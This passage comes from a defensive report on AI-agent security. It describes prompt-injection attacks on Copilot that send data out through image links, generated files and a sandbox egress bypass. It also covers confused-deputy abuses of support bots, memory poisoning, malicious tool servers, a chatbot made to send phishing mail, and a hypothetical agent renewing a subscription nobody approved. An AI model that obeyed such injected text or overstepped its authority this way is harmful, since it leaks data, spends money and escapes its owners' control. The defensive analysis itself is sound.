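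*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026. The team that found them had also found EchoLeak and is now part of the network security company Cato Networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacks again worked because Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's injection defences again failed to block them. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

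Each attack sent data out by a different route. One used an image address and Bing. Another made Copilot create a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background services later opened. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the employee had ended the conversation. The third ran code in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block.

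Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a pessimistic conclusion, but the patches support its claim that the flaws were real. Companies that had connected Copilot to their mail and files were exposed for weeks or months without knowing it, and they could not fix the flaws themselves.

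### Closing the ways out

Egress control is a technical limit on where an agent can send data. It works even if an attacker has fooled the model, because it stops the data from leaving. For an office assistant, it has to cover outgoing email, calls to outside tools, and the channels involved in the Copilot cases: images in answers, links in generated files, and code running on the vendor's servers.

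A company can start by blocking every destination and then allow only those that the assistant needs. But an approved destination may pass data on to other sites. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's list allowed every address under bing.com, including a service that fetched images from other sites. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend listing exact addresses, without wildcards that cover a whole domain. They also recommend sending permitted requests through a relay that the company controls, which can refuse to forward them to unknown servers.

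A check against leaks has to consider the data as well as the recipient, as CaMeL does with its tags. A supplier's address may be on the approved list, but the supplier should not receive a rival's prices. If a vendor runs the assistant, the company can't inspect all the routes itself, but it can ask the vendor for evidence that the limits work and can test them with harmless data. ReLeak is a good reason to do so, because the documentation was wrong about the code environment.

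### Access wider than the task

In SearchLeak, the attacker could reach whatever the signed-in employee could reach, which is often more than the employee needs or knows about. Suppose HR once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake. It may sit unopened in an obscure folder for years. Then the company installs an assistant that searches every file an employee has permission to read, and someone asks what a project manager earns. The assistant finds the spreadsheet and answers without bypassing any permissions, so the salary is exposed even though no attacker is involved.

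An assistant can make old mistakes in file sharing much more serious, because people can find a file without knowing where it is. An attacker who injects an instruction can use the assistant in the same way. The company can reduce both risks by correcting permissions before it connects the assistant and by leaving sensitive folders out of the index. The Next Web likewise notes that if Copilot indexes less, any future flaw exposes less. These measures take tedious administrative work and remove some useful answers along with the dangerous ones.

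An agent also tends to end up with more permissions than its task needs. An organisation may approve broad access at launch and never review it. ASD's ACSC also warns about software that checks permissions only when it starts up. If the company later withdraws a permission, the agent may keep acting on the earlier check. Checking permissions at every request avoids this.

### Insiders and the procurement agent

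A malicious employee already has a login and can talk to the assistant directly. If the assistant works with that employee's rights, it mainly makes snooping faster. The assistant is more dangerous if it has rights that the employee lacks, as with the update agent that deleted firewall logs for someone outside the IT group. To protect the evidence, ASD's ACSC recommends running agents where they cannot write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

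The same guidance gives a longer, invented example in which an organisation has a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

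An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had considered the tool a serious risk, but it gives the attacker access to the agent's privileges. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs show a trusted agent doing the kind of work it was installed to do, so nothing triggers an alert.

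The agent here is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the company's authority to carry out an attacker's request. The payment system confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments. To catch the fraud, it would also have to check who requested this payment and whether that person had the authority to request it, but no part of the system does this.

Several mistakes made the damage worse. The agent could both change a contract and approve a payment under it, which companies usually divide between two people. The other agents also accepted its output without checking it. If the attacker had been limited to the minor tool's own permissions, the compromise might have done little harm.

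### Add-ons, tool servers and memory

Agents often get their tools from other companies. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which programs called servers offer tools and data to agents. An employee might add a server that translates documents or looks up company registrations. The agent sends data to the server and receives text back, so a compromised server can steal the data and inject instructions into the text.

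ASD's ACSC describes "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under the name of a real one or a similar name, so an attacker may not need to break into a legitimate server. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions and choose those with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can write a description that makes the malicious tool more likely to be chosen. A tool may also be harmless when the company reviews it and load malicious code later.

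A company can keep a list of approved tools and versions and have a gateway block everything else. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises restricting who may switch on add-ons. Each tool should have an owner in the company who reviews its updates, and new functions should stay off until the review is finished. Scanning downloaded add-ons for malicious code can help, but in OpenAI's view it does not replace knowing where they came from or limiting what they can do.

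Two tools that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and post messages to an outside service could leak those records, even if a reviewer was right to approve each tool. So OpenAI recommends testing combinations as well as single tools. This becomes harder as the number of tools grows, because 20 tools already form 190 pairs. Giving each agent a small set of tools is more practical than testing every combination in the company.

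An injection can persist in the assistant's memory after the text that carried it is gone. Suppose a malicious document makes the assistant save a note that an outside address belongs to the company's auditors. Deleting the document does not remove the note, and weeks later the assistant may suggest that address when someone asks where to send the accounts. If several employees share the memory, a document that one of them opens can affect the others.

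TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis combined malicious links with this kind of memory poisoning in CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot that Microsoft patched in 2026. To limit the problem, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends checking information before the agent stores it, keeping each user's memory separate and deleting entries after a set time. Separation and deletion work even if nobody recognises the attack, so they are more certain than checking, which can miss a false note about an auditor's address because it looks like a true one.

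### Following one request through the system

Suppose an employee in accounts asks an assistant to compare a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and draft a reply about any differences. OpenAI's guide describes a chain of identities and permissions for requests like this. Here, it would work as follows.

1. **The employee signs in.** The company's single sign-on system confirms who is asking. The agent's runtime proves its own identity separately, so the employee never gives the agent a password.
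2. **The system issues a task token.** This is a digital record of the task, tied to the employee and to the runtime. It states the purpose and the limits, which here are to read one invoice and its purchase order and to prepare a draft.
3. **The agent's software exchanges the token for a narrower credential.** To read the purchase order, it receives a credential that works only for that action in the purchasing system and expires soon afterwards. A separate service keeps any long-lived keys. The credentials stay out of the text that the model reads, so an injection cannot make the model repeat them.
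4. **The purchasing system checks the authority again.** It looks at who is acting, for whom and for what purpose, and then allows or refuses the request. It does not assume that the agent has already checked.
5. **Egress control limits where the data can go.** The agent can save its draft in the employee's mailbox, but it cannot send the purchase order to an outside address.
6. **The log connects the whole chain.** An investigator can see that this employee started this task, that this agent carried it out, which records it read and what changed as a result.

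Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to fetch the payroll file and send it to a stranger. The model may obey and request the file, but the token does not cover payroll, so the agent gets no credential for it. If the instruction is to send the purchase order instead, the agent can read it but cannot send it out. The attacker can still affect the draft reply, for example by making the model overlook an overcharge, and the employee has to notice the error when reading it.

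The protection also depends on how precise the task is. A request to compare two documents needs only a narrow token. If an employee asks the assistant to "sort out my inbox", the system must either issue a very broad token or keep asking for more permission. The employee's request and the company's rules must determine what the token covers. If the model could extend the token after reading the invoice, the invoice's author could gain more access by putting instructions in it.

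Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't take effect immediately when the company suspends an agent. Credentials already issued may work until they expire, so the other systems need to be notified of the suspension. The log is also a risk if it contains every email the agent read, because attackers could steal that confidential data from it. OpenAI suggests recording the decisions and references to the documents while keeping as little of their content as possible.

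Some parts of this chain, such as single sign-on and short-lived credentials, are well established, but the rules for applying them to agents are less settled. One of the proposals that OpenAI cites is still a draft, not an official internet standard. A company that buys agents from several vendors may therefore find that the agents describe a task in different ways, or that some cannot describe it at all.

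### The invoice agent and the subscription

The value of a task token is clearest when no attacker is involved, as when OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription. Suppose the agent has a credential for paying approved suppliers up to £500, and the subscription costs £300 and comes from an approved supplier. The payment system would allow the payment, although nobody has agreed to another year's contract.

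The company needs to limit the agent's authority to its task, which is to pay invoices that someone has already approved. The payment system could enforce this by requiring an approved invoice number with each payment. A renewal has no such number yet, so the system would refuse the payment, and the agent would pass the question to someone who may sign contracts for the company. A lower spending limit would not solve the problem, because even a small payment could commit the company to a renewal.

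If that person agrees, the system can issue a permission that covers only this renewal and expires afterwards. It should not add "renew subscriptions" to the agent's permanent rights, or the agent would gradually gain the authority that made the procurement agent dangerous. Meanwhile, the agent can keep paying the routine invoices.

A second model could also review the agent's actions and flag the renewal as unusual. This might catch cases that no rule covers. But the reviewer is a model too, and it may approve the renewal because of the claim that a lapse would hold up the invoices. OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

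If the person with authority is on holiday, the refusal may let the subscription lapse and cause more trouble than an unwanted renewal would have. A company could reduce this risk by approving certain renewals in advance, up to a fixed price and length. It also has to choose carefully what needs approval, since people who receive too many requests stop reading them. When the system blocks something, it should show staff which rule applied and how to get an exception. Otherwise they may look for a tool with fewer rules.

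### The employee's rights or the agent's own

An assistant that acts with the employee's rights can open only what that employee can open, so an insider gains no new access by asking it. The company can also use its existing permissions. This design suits an assistant that searches files for one person at a time.

But those rights were designed for a person with many duties, and the assistant gets all of them for every task. When a finance director asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a prompt injection in one message can exploit all of the director's access. The logs may also not distinguish the director's actions from those the assistant took in the director's name. If the company suspects a compromise, it may have to block the director's account to stop the assistant.

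An agent with its own identity avoids these problems. The company can give it access only to invoices, and can tell from the log which actions were the agent's. Security staff can suspend it without affecting anyone's login. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents so that systems can refuse unknown ones.

When such an agent serves a whole department, it needs access to everything that anyone there might ask for, so a junior employee may get an answer from a file that only the manager can open. The procurement agent had the same weakness. Such an agent's keys are also valuable to a thief, especially if they never change or several agents share them.

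The token chain combines the two identities, so the agent acts under its own name, on behalf of a named person, for a stated task. A system can then allow a request only if the agent's role, the person's rights and the task all permit it. The junior employee can't use the agent to read the manager's file without the right to see it, and the injection in the director's mail can't reach the payroll because the task doesn't cover it. Under this rule, Hardy's compiler would not have overwritten the billing file, since the user who named the file had no right to write to it.

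This works only if the system that holds the data can process all three pieces of information. An old accounting program may recognise only a single account name and password. A gateway in front of it can do the checks, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the program. When an agent runs overnight, there may be no employee behind the request whose rights could limit it, so the agent's own role has to be especially narrow.

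### Why data access and delegated authority dominate

Most other improvements to a staff assistant help less. Stronger sign-in keeps strangers from typing to it, but EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived by email. A company should prefer a more resistant model because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but it doesn't limit what a successful attacker gets, and it would not have kept the salary spreadsheet private. Availability matters too, but most offices can manage without an assistant for an afternoon.

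How bad a failure can be depends largely on what the assistant can read and what it may do in someone's name. The company can decide both itself, even if it buys the assistant as a service. Customers could not repair Microsoft's link filter in 2025, but each could decide whether to give Copilot access to the files on a planned merger.

The official advice is stricter than common practice. ASD's ACSC recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that searches a lawyer's mailbox. Many companies would object that they want an assistant precisely to search such material. They could add that employees without an approved assistant may paste the same documents into an unapproved one, where the company has no control over them.

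The objection is reasonable, but a company can divide the work between assistants instead of building one that can do everything. In the spirit of the Rule of Two, a legal department could have one assistant that searches all its internal files but cannot read outside mail or send anything out. A second assistant could read a supplier's messages and draft replies, with access only to that supplier's correspondence and contract. The lawyers would sometimes have to copy information between the two by hand, but a malicious email from the supplier could expose at most that supplier's file.

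## What changes when anyone can talk to the agent?

A company that puts an agent on its website has to assume that some of its users are attackers. Anyone can open the chat, often without signing in, and an attacker who fails can start a new chat and try again. The Frontier Model Forum considers agents on public channels more exposed to untrusted input.

The agent also reads text from outside the chat, such as earlier tickets, delivery notes and product reviews, much of it written by outsiders. It usually works through a standing company account, because customers have no login of their own for the order database or the payment system. That account can often open every customer's orders, although the agent serves one person at a time. Like the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy", the agent acts partly for the user and partly for the company.

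A customer-facing agent may be authorised to pay refunds, change delivery addresses or reset passwords. Its answers also count as the company's statements, and the company may have to honour them. A refund or password reset takes seconds. The company may recover money paid out by mistake, but it can't undo showing a customer's home address to a stalker. It can switch the agent off and send customers to its staff, if it still has enough of them, but a customer whose account has been stolen can only ask the company for help.

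### How repetition turns a small risk into a large one

Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker who tries once has a 0.1% chance. For many tries, it is easiest to start with the chance that they all fail. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then 1 − p is the chance that it fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that n attempts all fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

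1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 99.995% after 10,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, the company would need a model against which only about one attempt in a million succeeds. A staff assistant may never face 10,000 attacks, but one person with a script could send that many to a shop's agent over a weekend.

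The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Adaptive attackers break this assumption because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse or share it, and the next attempt's chance of success is much higher than one in 1,000.

The formula can also overstate the risk. Sending the same failed text 1,000 times may achieve little, and some tasks are harder to attack than others. In the tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, while the formula would give 3.0%. The formula shows roughly how quickly a small risk grows, but it cannot forecast a particular attack.

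A company can reduce p by choosing a more resistant model and n by limiting how often people can try. If each account can make 20 attempts a day, an attacker with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt has about a 2% chance of succeeding each day. With 100 fake accounts, the daily chance is about 86%. A limit on each account therefore gives little protection if accounts are easy to create.

### The Instagram takeovers

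In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool for help. The tool, High Touch Support, helped locked-out users regain access and could have password reset links sent to them. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check that the email address a requester gave matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to strangers.

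The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The true number may be lower. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the logins.

According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), the targets included the Obama White House account and short usernames that thieves can resell. Attackers used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in the same area as the account's owner.

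Accounts of the attack differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, protected people. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only if the owner had not switched it on. Meta's account is probably more reliable because the company had the login records and was writing to a state regulator, although it also had reason to play down the damage.

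The Decoder describes the case as both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. "Confused deputy" fits better, because the tool was meant to reset passwords and the attackers did not have to override its instructions. Meta blames a bug in separate code and maintains that the tool worked as intended. Even a model immune to prompt injection might have passed on the same request. The system needed ordinary software to compare two email addresses and refuse the request if they differed.

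Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove their identity again. Some victims told reporters that they could not reach a person through the normal support channels. A manual review reportedly took days, while thieves could sell a stolen username within minutes.

### Acting as someone else on a shared platform

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle support requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can also take messages from outside programs such as Slack. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a stranger could use such a connection to act as any user whose email address they knew. MITRE lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-12420*.

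ServiceNow had made two mistakes. It had shipped certain connections with the same secret key for every customer, so anyone who learned the key could contact the chatbot of any organisation where those connections were active. The software also matched callers to user accounts by email address alone, without asking for a password or second factor, so an organisation's single sign-on gave no protection.

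Costello considered these mistakes a fairly small risk on their own, because an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. They became dangerous because the chatbot was connected to AI agents. A sample agent included with the product could create almost any kind of record, including user accounts. Costello showed that a stranger could pose as an administrator and have this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent complied because the system mistook the stranger for an administrator, who would have been entitled to make that request.

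ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after the report and removed the sample agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells security for this kind of software, so it has an interest in saying so. It still sensibly advises companies to require a second factor before linking an outside identity to an account, and to remove agents that nobody uses. Costello found that an agent could run through this route even if the organisation had never made it available in a chat channel.

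### Keeping one customer's data from another

Many companies rent their support agent from a vendor that serves other companies from the same platform. Each company is a tenant, and tenant isolation keeps one tenant's data and sessions separate from another's. If it fails, a single attack can affect hundreds of businesses.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce. The tokens let Drift into those databases without a password, so the thieves could use them to enter as if they were Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large amounts of data between 8 August and at least 18 August.

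The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys that could let them steal from other systems. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift application's tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

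The chat agent's vendor held keys to many companies' databases, and the keys worked for anyone who had them, so an attacker could cause this damage without fooling the agent. A business could have reduced its own loss by giving Drift access only to the records a sales chat needs and by keeping passwords out of its customer database.

On a shared platform, the vendor's server should attach the tenant's identity to every database query, document search, saved memory and cached answer. Each tenant also needs its own keys, which ServiceNow's customers did not have for the connections Costello examined. The server must filter out other tenants' data before the model receives any text. If the model receives another tenant's documents with instructions to ignore them, an attacker needs only one prompt that makes the model quote them.

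Customers of the same shop also need their information kept separate from each other's. One customer may tell the agent about an illness to explain a late return. If the agent saves that in a memory shared by all its chats, it could later repeat it to a stranger.

### How one weak component reaches the refunds

ASD's ACSC describes how an attack could spread through a support system without anyone attacking the chat. In its hypothetical scenario, an organisation uses separate agents for tickets, billing and refunds, then adds a scheduling component from another company. The organisation does not thoroughly review the component's privileges and grants it broad access when the system starts.

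An attacker then compromises the scheduling component. The ticket agent still relies on old permission decisions, so the attacker can use it to perform sensitive account functions. Because the barriers between agents are also poor, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, reads customers' data and manipulates payments.

A fresh permission check on every request would have stopped the first step if it had covered who was asking and for which customer. Separate credentials and network barriers for the refund agent would have limited the second step. The refund agent should also check the ticket agent's requests before paying.

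### Promises, messages and bills

A support agent can cost its owner money just by giving a wrong answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its rule, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

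In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

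The damages were small, and a decision by one province's small-claims tribunal does not settle the law elsewhere. But a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and damages for 1,000 travellers with the same claim would come to about 650,000 dollars. The decision also depended on Moffatt having reasonably relied on the answer. Someone who tricks an agent into offering a kettle for a penny would find that much harder to prove. Honest customers who receive wrong answers may therefore be a greater legal risk than people who trick the agent.

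A company can reduce this risk by showing customers the approved text of a rule instead of the model's version of it. Software should calculate prices and discounts, and an offer should count only when the shop's order system has issued it. The agent can still explain things, though a careless explanation may mislead someone.

An agent that resists attacks may still fail to follow policy with honest customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how well agents follow policy in simulated shop and airline support. One model plays the customer, while the agent has a written policy and tools that can change a database. The test compares the final database with the correct result. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight tries was below 25%.

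Developers have since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, so these scores do not describe current agents. Measuring repeated success is still useful, because a company needs the right result for every customer. If attempts were independent, an agent that gets a case right 90% of the time would get it right eight times in a row only about 43% of the time.

Attackers can also use an agent to send harmful messages to other people. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes research by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. Some support chatbots let users request a copy of the conversation by email. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot treated him as a real customer. He then got it to write a phishing message and send it from the company's own support address. Companies paid him more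 than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in their support chatbots.

A company can prevent this by sending transcripts only to an address it has already verified for that customer. Other harmful output, such as insults or advice to open a kettle while it is plugged in, stays in the chat. Filters can catch some of it. Limiting the agent to a narrow set of subjects also reduces it, but customers then get less help with unusual problems.

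Some attackers only want to run up the bill. They make a system consume too much computing power, memory or paid access to other services, which ASD's ACSC calls a "sponge attack". If a long conversation costs a shop 10p, 500,000 automated ones would cost £50,000, even if the agent never broke a rule. The shop can limit message length, tool calls per conversation and conversations per source.

The shop also needs a limit on total spending, but an attacker could use up the whole budget to shut out other customers. To avoid this, it can reserve part of the budget for people who have signed in and offer everyone else an ordinary contact form when the rest runs out.

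### Working through a refund

Suppose a customer whose kettle arrived broken wants £40 back. They first sign in on the shop's normal login page, outside the conversation. The server stores their customer ID in the session, its record of the visit. The model cannot choose or change this ID, so a customer gains nothing by claiming in the chat to be someone else.

For customers without an account, the server can send a one-time code to the email address on the order. It must take that address from the order record and never from the chat, or it would repeat the Instagram mistake. An order number is weak proof of identity because it may appear on the packaging or in an email the customer has forwarded.

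The model then requests the payment by sending the refund software only an order number and a reason. The software gets everything else from the shop's records.

| Detail | Where it comes from | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The session | The session is still valid |
| Order number | The chat, through the model | The order belongs to this customer, and the shop has not already refunded it |
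| Reason | The chat, through the model | It is on a fixed list, and the time for returns has not run out |
| Amount | The order record | It does not exceed the price paid or the £50 limit |
| Destination | The payment record | It is the card or account that paid for the order |

If a customer types that the agent is in test mode and must refund £500, the model may treat this as true, but it can't pass the figure on because the refund tool has no field for an amount. If the model sends another customer's order number, the software rejects the request. The software should give the same reply when an order does not exist. Otherwise, an attacker could use the agent to find out which order numbers are real.

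The software repeats these checks for every request, even if it approved one for the same customer a minute earlier, because the session may have expired since then or staff may have frozen the account. The shop refunds each order only once, so an attacker cannot repeat a successful request on the same order. The shop can also cap automatic refunds at, say, £1,000 a day and send further requests to staff. An attacker who got past the other checks could then take no more than that amount each day.

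None of this shows whether the kettle was broken. Asking the customer to confirm the claim would not help, since a fraudster would confirm it. A photograph is weak evidence too, since it can be faked. The Instagram attackers reportedly got past some identity checks with AI-generated videos made from their victims' public photographs. The shop could insist on getting the kettle back before it pays, but this adds postage costs and annoys honest customers. For cheap goods, it may be better to accept some false claims and look for accounts, cards or addresses with unusually many refunds.

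Human staff also receive false claims, but an agent can receive thousands in a day from people who tell each other what worked. Rate limits should therefore count requests by account, payment card and network address together, because an attacker can change any one of them. The limits on network addresses should not be too strict, since everyone in a university or large office may share one.

Someone who only wants to know the returns policy should not have to sign in. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials. A shop could similarly give its agent no access to orders or payments until the customer proves who they are. An anonymous attacker could still make the agent say something foolish, but could not use it to reach another customer's data.

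### When staff should take over

Account recovery is difficult to automate because the people who need it cannot pass the usual checks. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device that the company has already verified. That protects most users, but not someone who has lost access to both. Staff can ask them for other evidence and impose a waiting period during which the real owner can object. An honest customer may then be locked out for days, and may lose income if they earn a living through the account.

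Attackers can deceive staff as well. The ServiceNow flaw let an impostor message a human support worker under a trusted user's name. When an agent hands a case to staff, they therefore need to see what the server has verified, separately from what the customer has claimed. A summary written by the model is a poor substitute, because the customer may have influenced it. If the agent reports that "the customer has confirmed their identity", a busy employee may accept this without checking how it was confirmed.

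### Why identity, isolation and scale come first

A model more resistant to prompt injection would have done little to prevent the Instagram, ServiceNow and Drift cases. The first two systems accepted weak proof of identity, and the Drift thieves used stolen keys. But these three cases are not a fair sample, because companies often have to report stolen accounts and data, while a successful prompt injection may look like an ordinary conversation and go unnoticed. The tests of direct injection also show that people can make agents break their rules.

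Strong identity checks and isolation limit the damage from those attacks too. If the server identifies the customer and gives the agent only that customer's records, an attacker who takes control of the model gains access mainly to their own records. A company running a public agent must first make sure that one person's conversation can never use another person's rights, whereas with a staff assistant it already knows who is asking and has to worry about how much the assistant can read.

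The remaining harms are mostly small individually but large in total, such as false refund claims, wrong promises and computing bills. A shop can tolerate one undeserved £40 refund but not 10,000 of them. Limits on single actions do not solve this, so the company also needs to limit the totals and have someone watch how quickly they grow.

Security priorities depend on the service. For a clinic or a bank, one leaked record may be worse than a month of fraudulent refunds, so isolation deserves the most attention. A museum's agent that only gives opening hours and ticket prices needs no login, and the museum can concentrate on preventing wrong answers and limiting the cost of running the agent.

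## What can go wrong when an agent is connected to industrial equipment?

The users of an industrial agent are operators, engineers, maintenance staff and sometimes the equipment maker's support team, so an attacker can't open a chat and try 1,000 times, as they could on a shop's website. But one successful attack may be enough, because a wrong command to a valve can injure someone, wreck a machine or cut off a town's water.

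The agent reads sensor data, alarms, manuals and maintenance notes. Machines produce much of this information, and contractors and suppliers write some of the rest. The agent usually works through its own account, because a task like a nightly check of 200 pumps isn't done on behalf of a particular employee. Agents vary widely in what they can change. The IEEE Computer Society describes today's deployments as early investigations, in which an agent might recommend a new maintenance schedule and an operator decides whether to adopt it. An agent with write access could change a set point or stop a motor itself.

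CISA warns that if AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator can restore a set point in seconds, but that won't undo an injury or a burst pipe that the wrong setting has already caused. Switching off the agent is usually easy, but it doesn't stop the process or restart a pump that the agent has stopped. Staff therefore need to know what the ordinary controls will do without the agent.

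### Old equipment that accepts any command

Engineers designed many controllers for isolated networks and assumed that anyone who could connect was allowed to. These controllers often cannot authenticate a command (check who sent it). Owners often cannot patch them either, because the maker no longer supplies updates or the plant can't stop long enough to install them. "Zero trust" security checks every request instead of trusting the network it comes from. When the consultancy Booz Allen (2026) surveyed more than 100 people involved in IT and cybersecurity decisions in the US government, old equipment that cannot support modern security controls topped the list of obstacles to zero trust in operational technology (OT).

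An old programmable logic controller (PLC), unlike a company's purchasing system, cannot check who is sending a command or on whose behalf. An agent that can reach the PLC over the network can therefore use every command the PLC accepts, including those outside the agent's instructions or assigned role. Something between the agent and the PLC has to block the commands the agent should not send.

### The ten risks in the official guidance

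CISA's guidance lists ten risks of using AI in OT, with their possible effects. The examples below apply them to the maintenance agent.

| Risk | Example | Effects that CISA lists include |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Hidden text in a manual changes the agent's advice | Safety risks, lost availability, a compromise that spreads |
| Data quality | A badly fitted sensor gives poor readings | Reduced safety and availability |
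| Drift | New pumps vibrate differently from the old ones | Lost productivity, reduced safety |
| Lack of explainability | Nobody can tell why the agent wants a pump stopped | Longer recovery, harder troubleshooting |
| False alarms | The plant stops a healthy pump | Reduced availability, safety risks |
| Regulatory compliance | The plant cannot show an inspector how the agent reached a decision | Financial losses, safety risks |
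| Dependency | Staff stop checking the pumps themselves | Dependence on technology, harder troubleshooting |
| Interoperability | The agent cannot use an old controller's data format | Higher maintenance costs, difficult recovery |
| Complexity | The agent needs another server, which can also fail | Safety risks, harder troubleshooting |
| Reliability | The agent invents a pressure limit | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, halted production |

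Only two of CISA's ten entries, cybersecurity and data quality, mention attackers. The other eight describe ways an agent can cause problems without an attack.

### Entry from the business network or a vendor's cloud

A maintenance agent on the business network needs a connection to the plant to get data from it. If the connection also lets the agent send requests into the plant, an attacker who takes over the agent's server can use the same route. The business network is also easier to attack than the plant's, because staff read email and browse the web there.

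Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute simulated a well-protected business network and told AI models to gain administrative control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network had no industrial equipment. The result is still a good reason for a plant not to rely on its business network to keep attackers out.

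How far an intruder gets from there depends on the plant's network. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact on "flat" networks, which have few internal barriers. The same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to manage in plants with better barriers.

Attackers could also get into a plant through a vendor's product that the plant bought for another purpose. According to CISA, some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and a vendor may not disclose every function that connects to the outside. SANS also draws attention to cloud-connected AI that can write to control systems. If a vendor had standing access to plants, its credentials would be far more dangerous than those stolen in the Drift thefts. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without the vendor's cloud,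 and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

### False notes and false readings

Suppose an attacker steals a contractor's login to the maintenance system and adds a note that the vibration sensor on pump 7 is faulty and its readings should be ignored until the next service. The agent reads the note and leaves pump 7 out of its recommendations, and weeks later the pump seizes. The note looks routine, so a filter would probably miss it. An altered manual from a supplier could have the same effect.

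An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it any instruction. If someone changes the vibration readings before they reach the historian, the agent will reason correctly from false data and conclude that the pump is healthy. CaMeL and similar designs would not detect the change. The operator may be deceived too if the control-room screen uses the same readings.

CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. A technician standing beside a pump, for example, might hear a bearing grinding. In-person checks work only if people can safely approach the equipment and the plant still sends someone to look.

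False data can also cause losses after the plant has removed the attacker. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical factory that finds an intruder in its production system just before a shipment of precision parts. The machines work, but the temperature and inspection records may be false, so the factory cannot prove that the parts are sound and may be left with a warehouse full of goods that no customer will accept.

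### Drift, invented facts and false alarms

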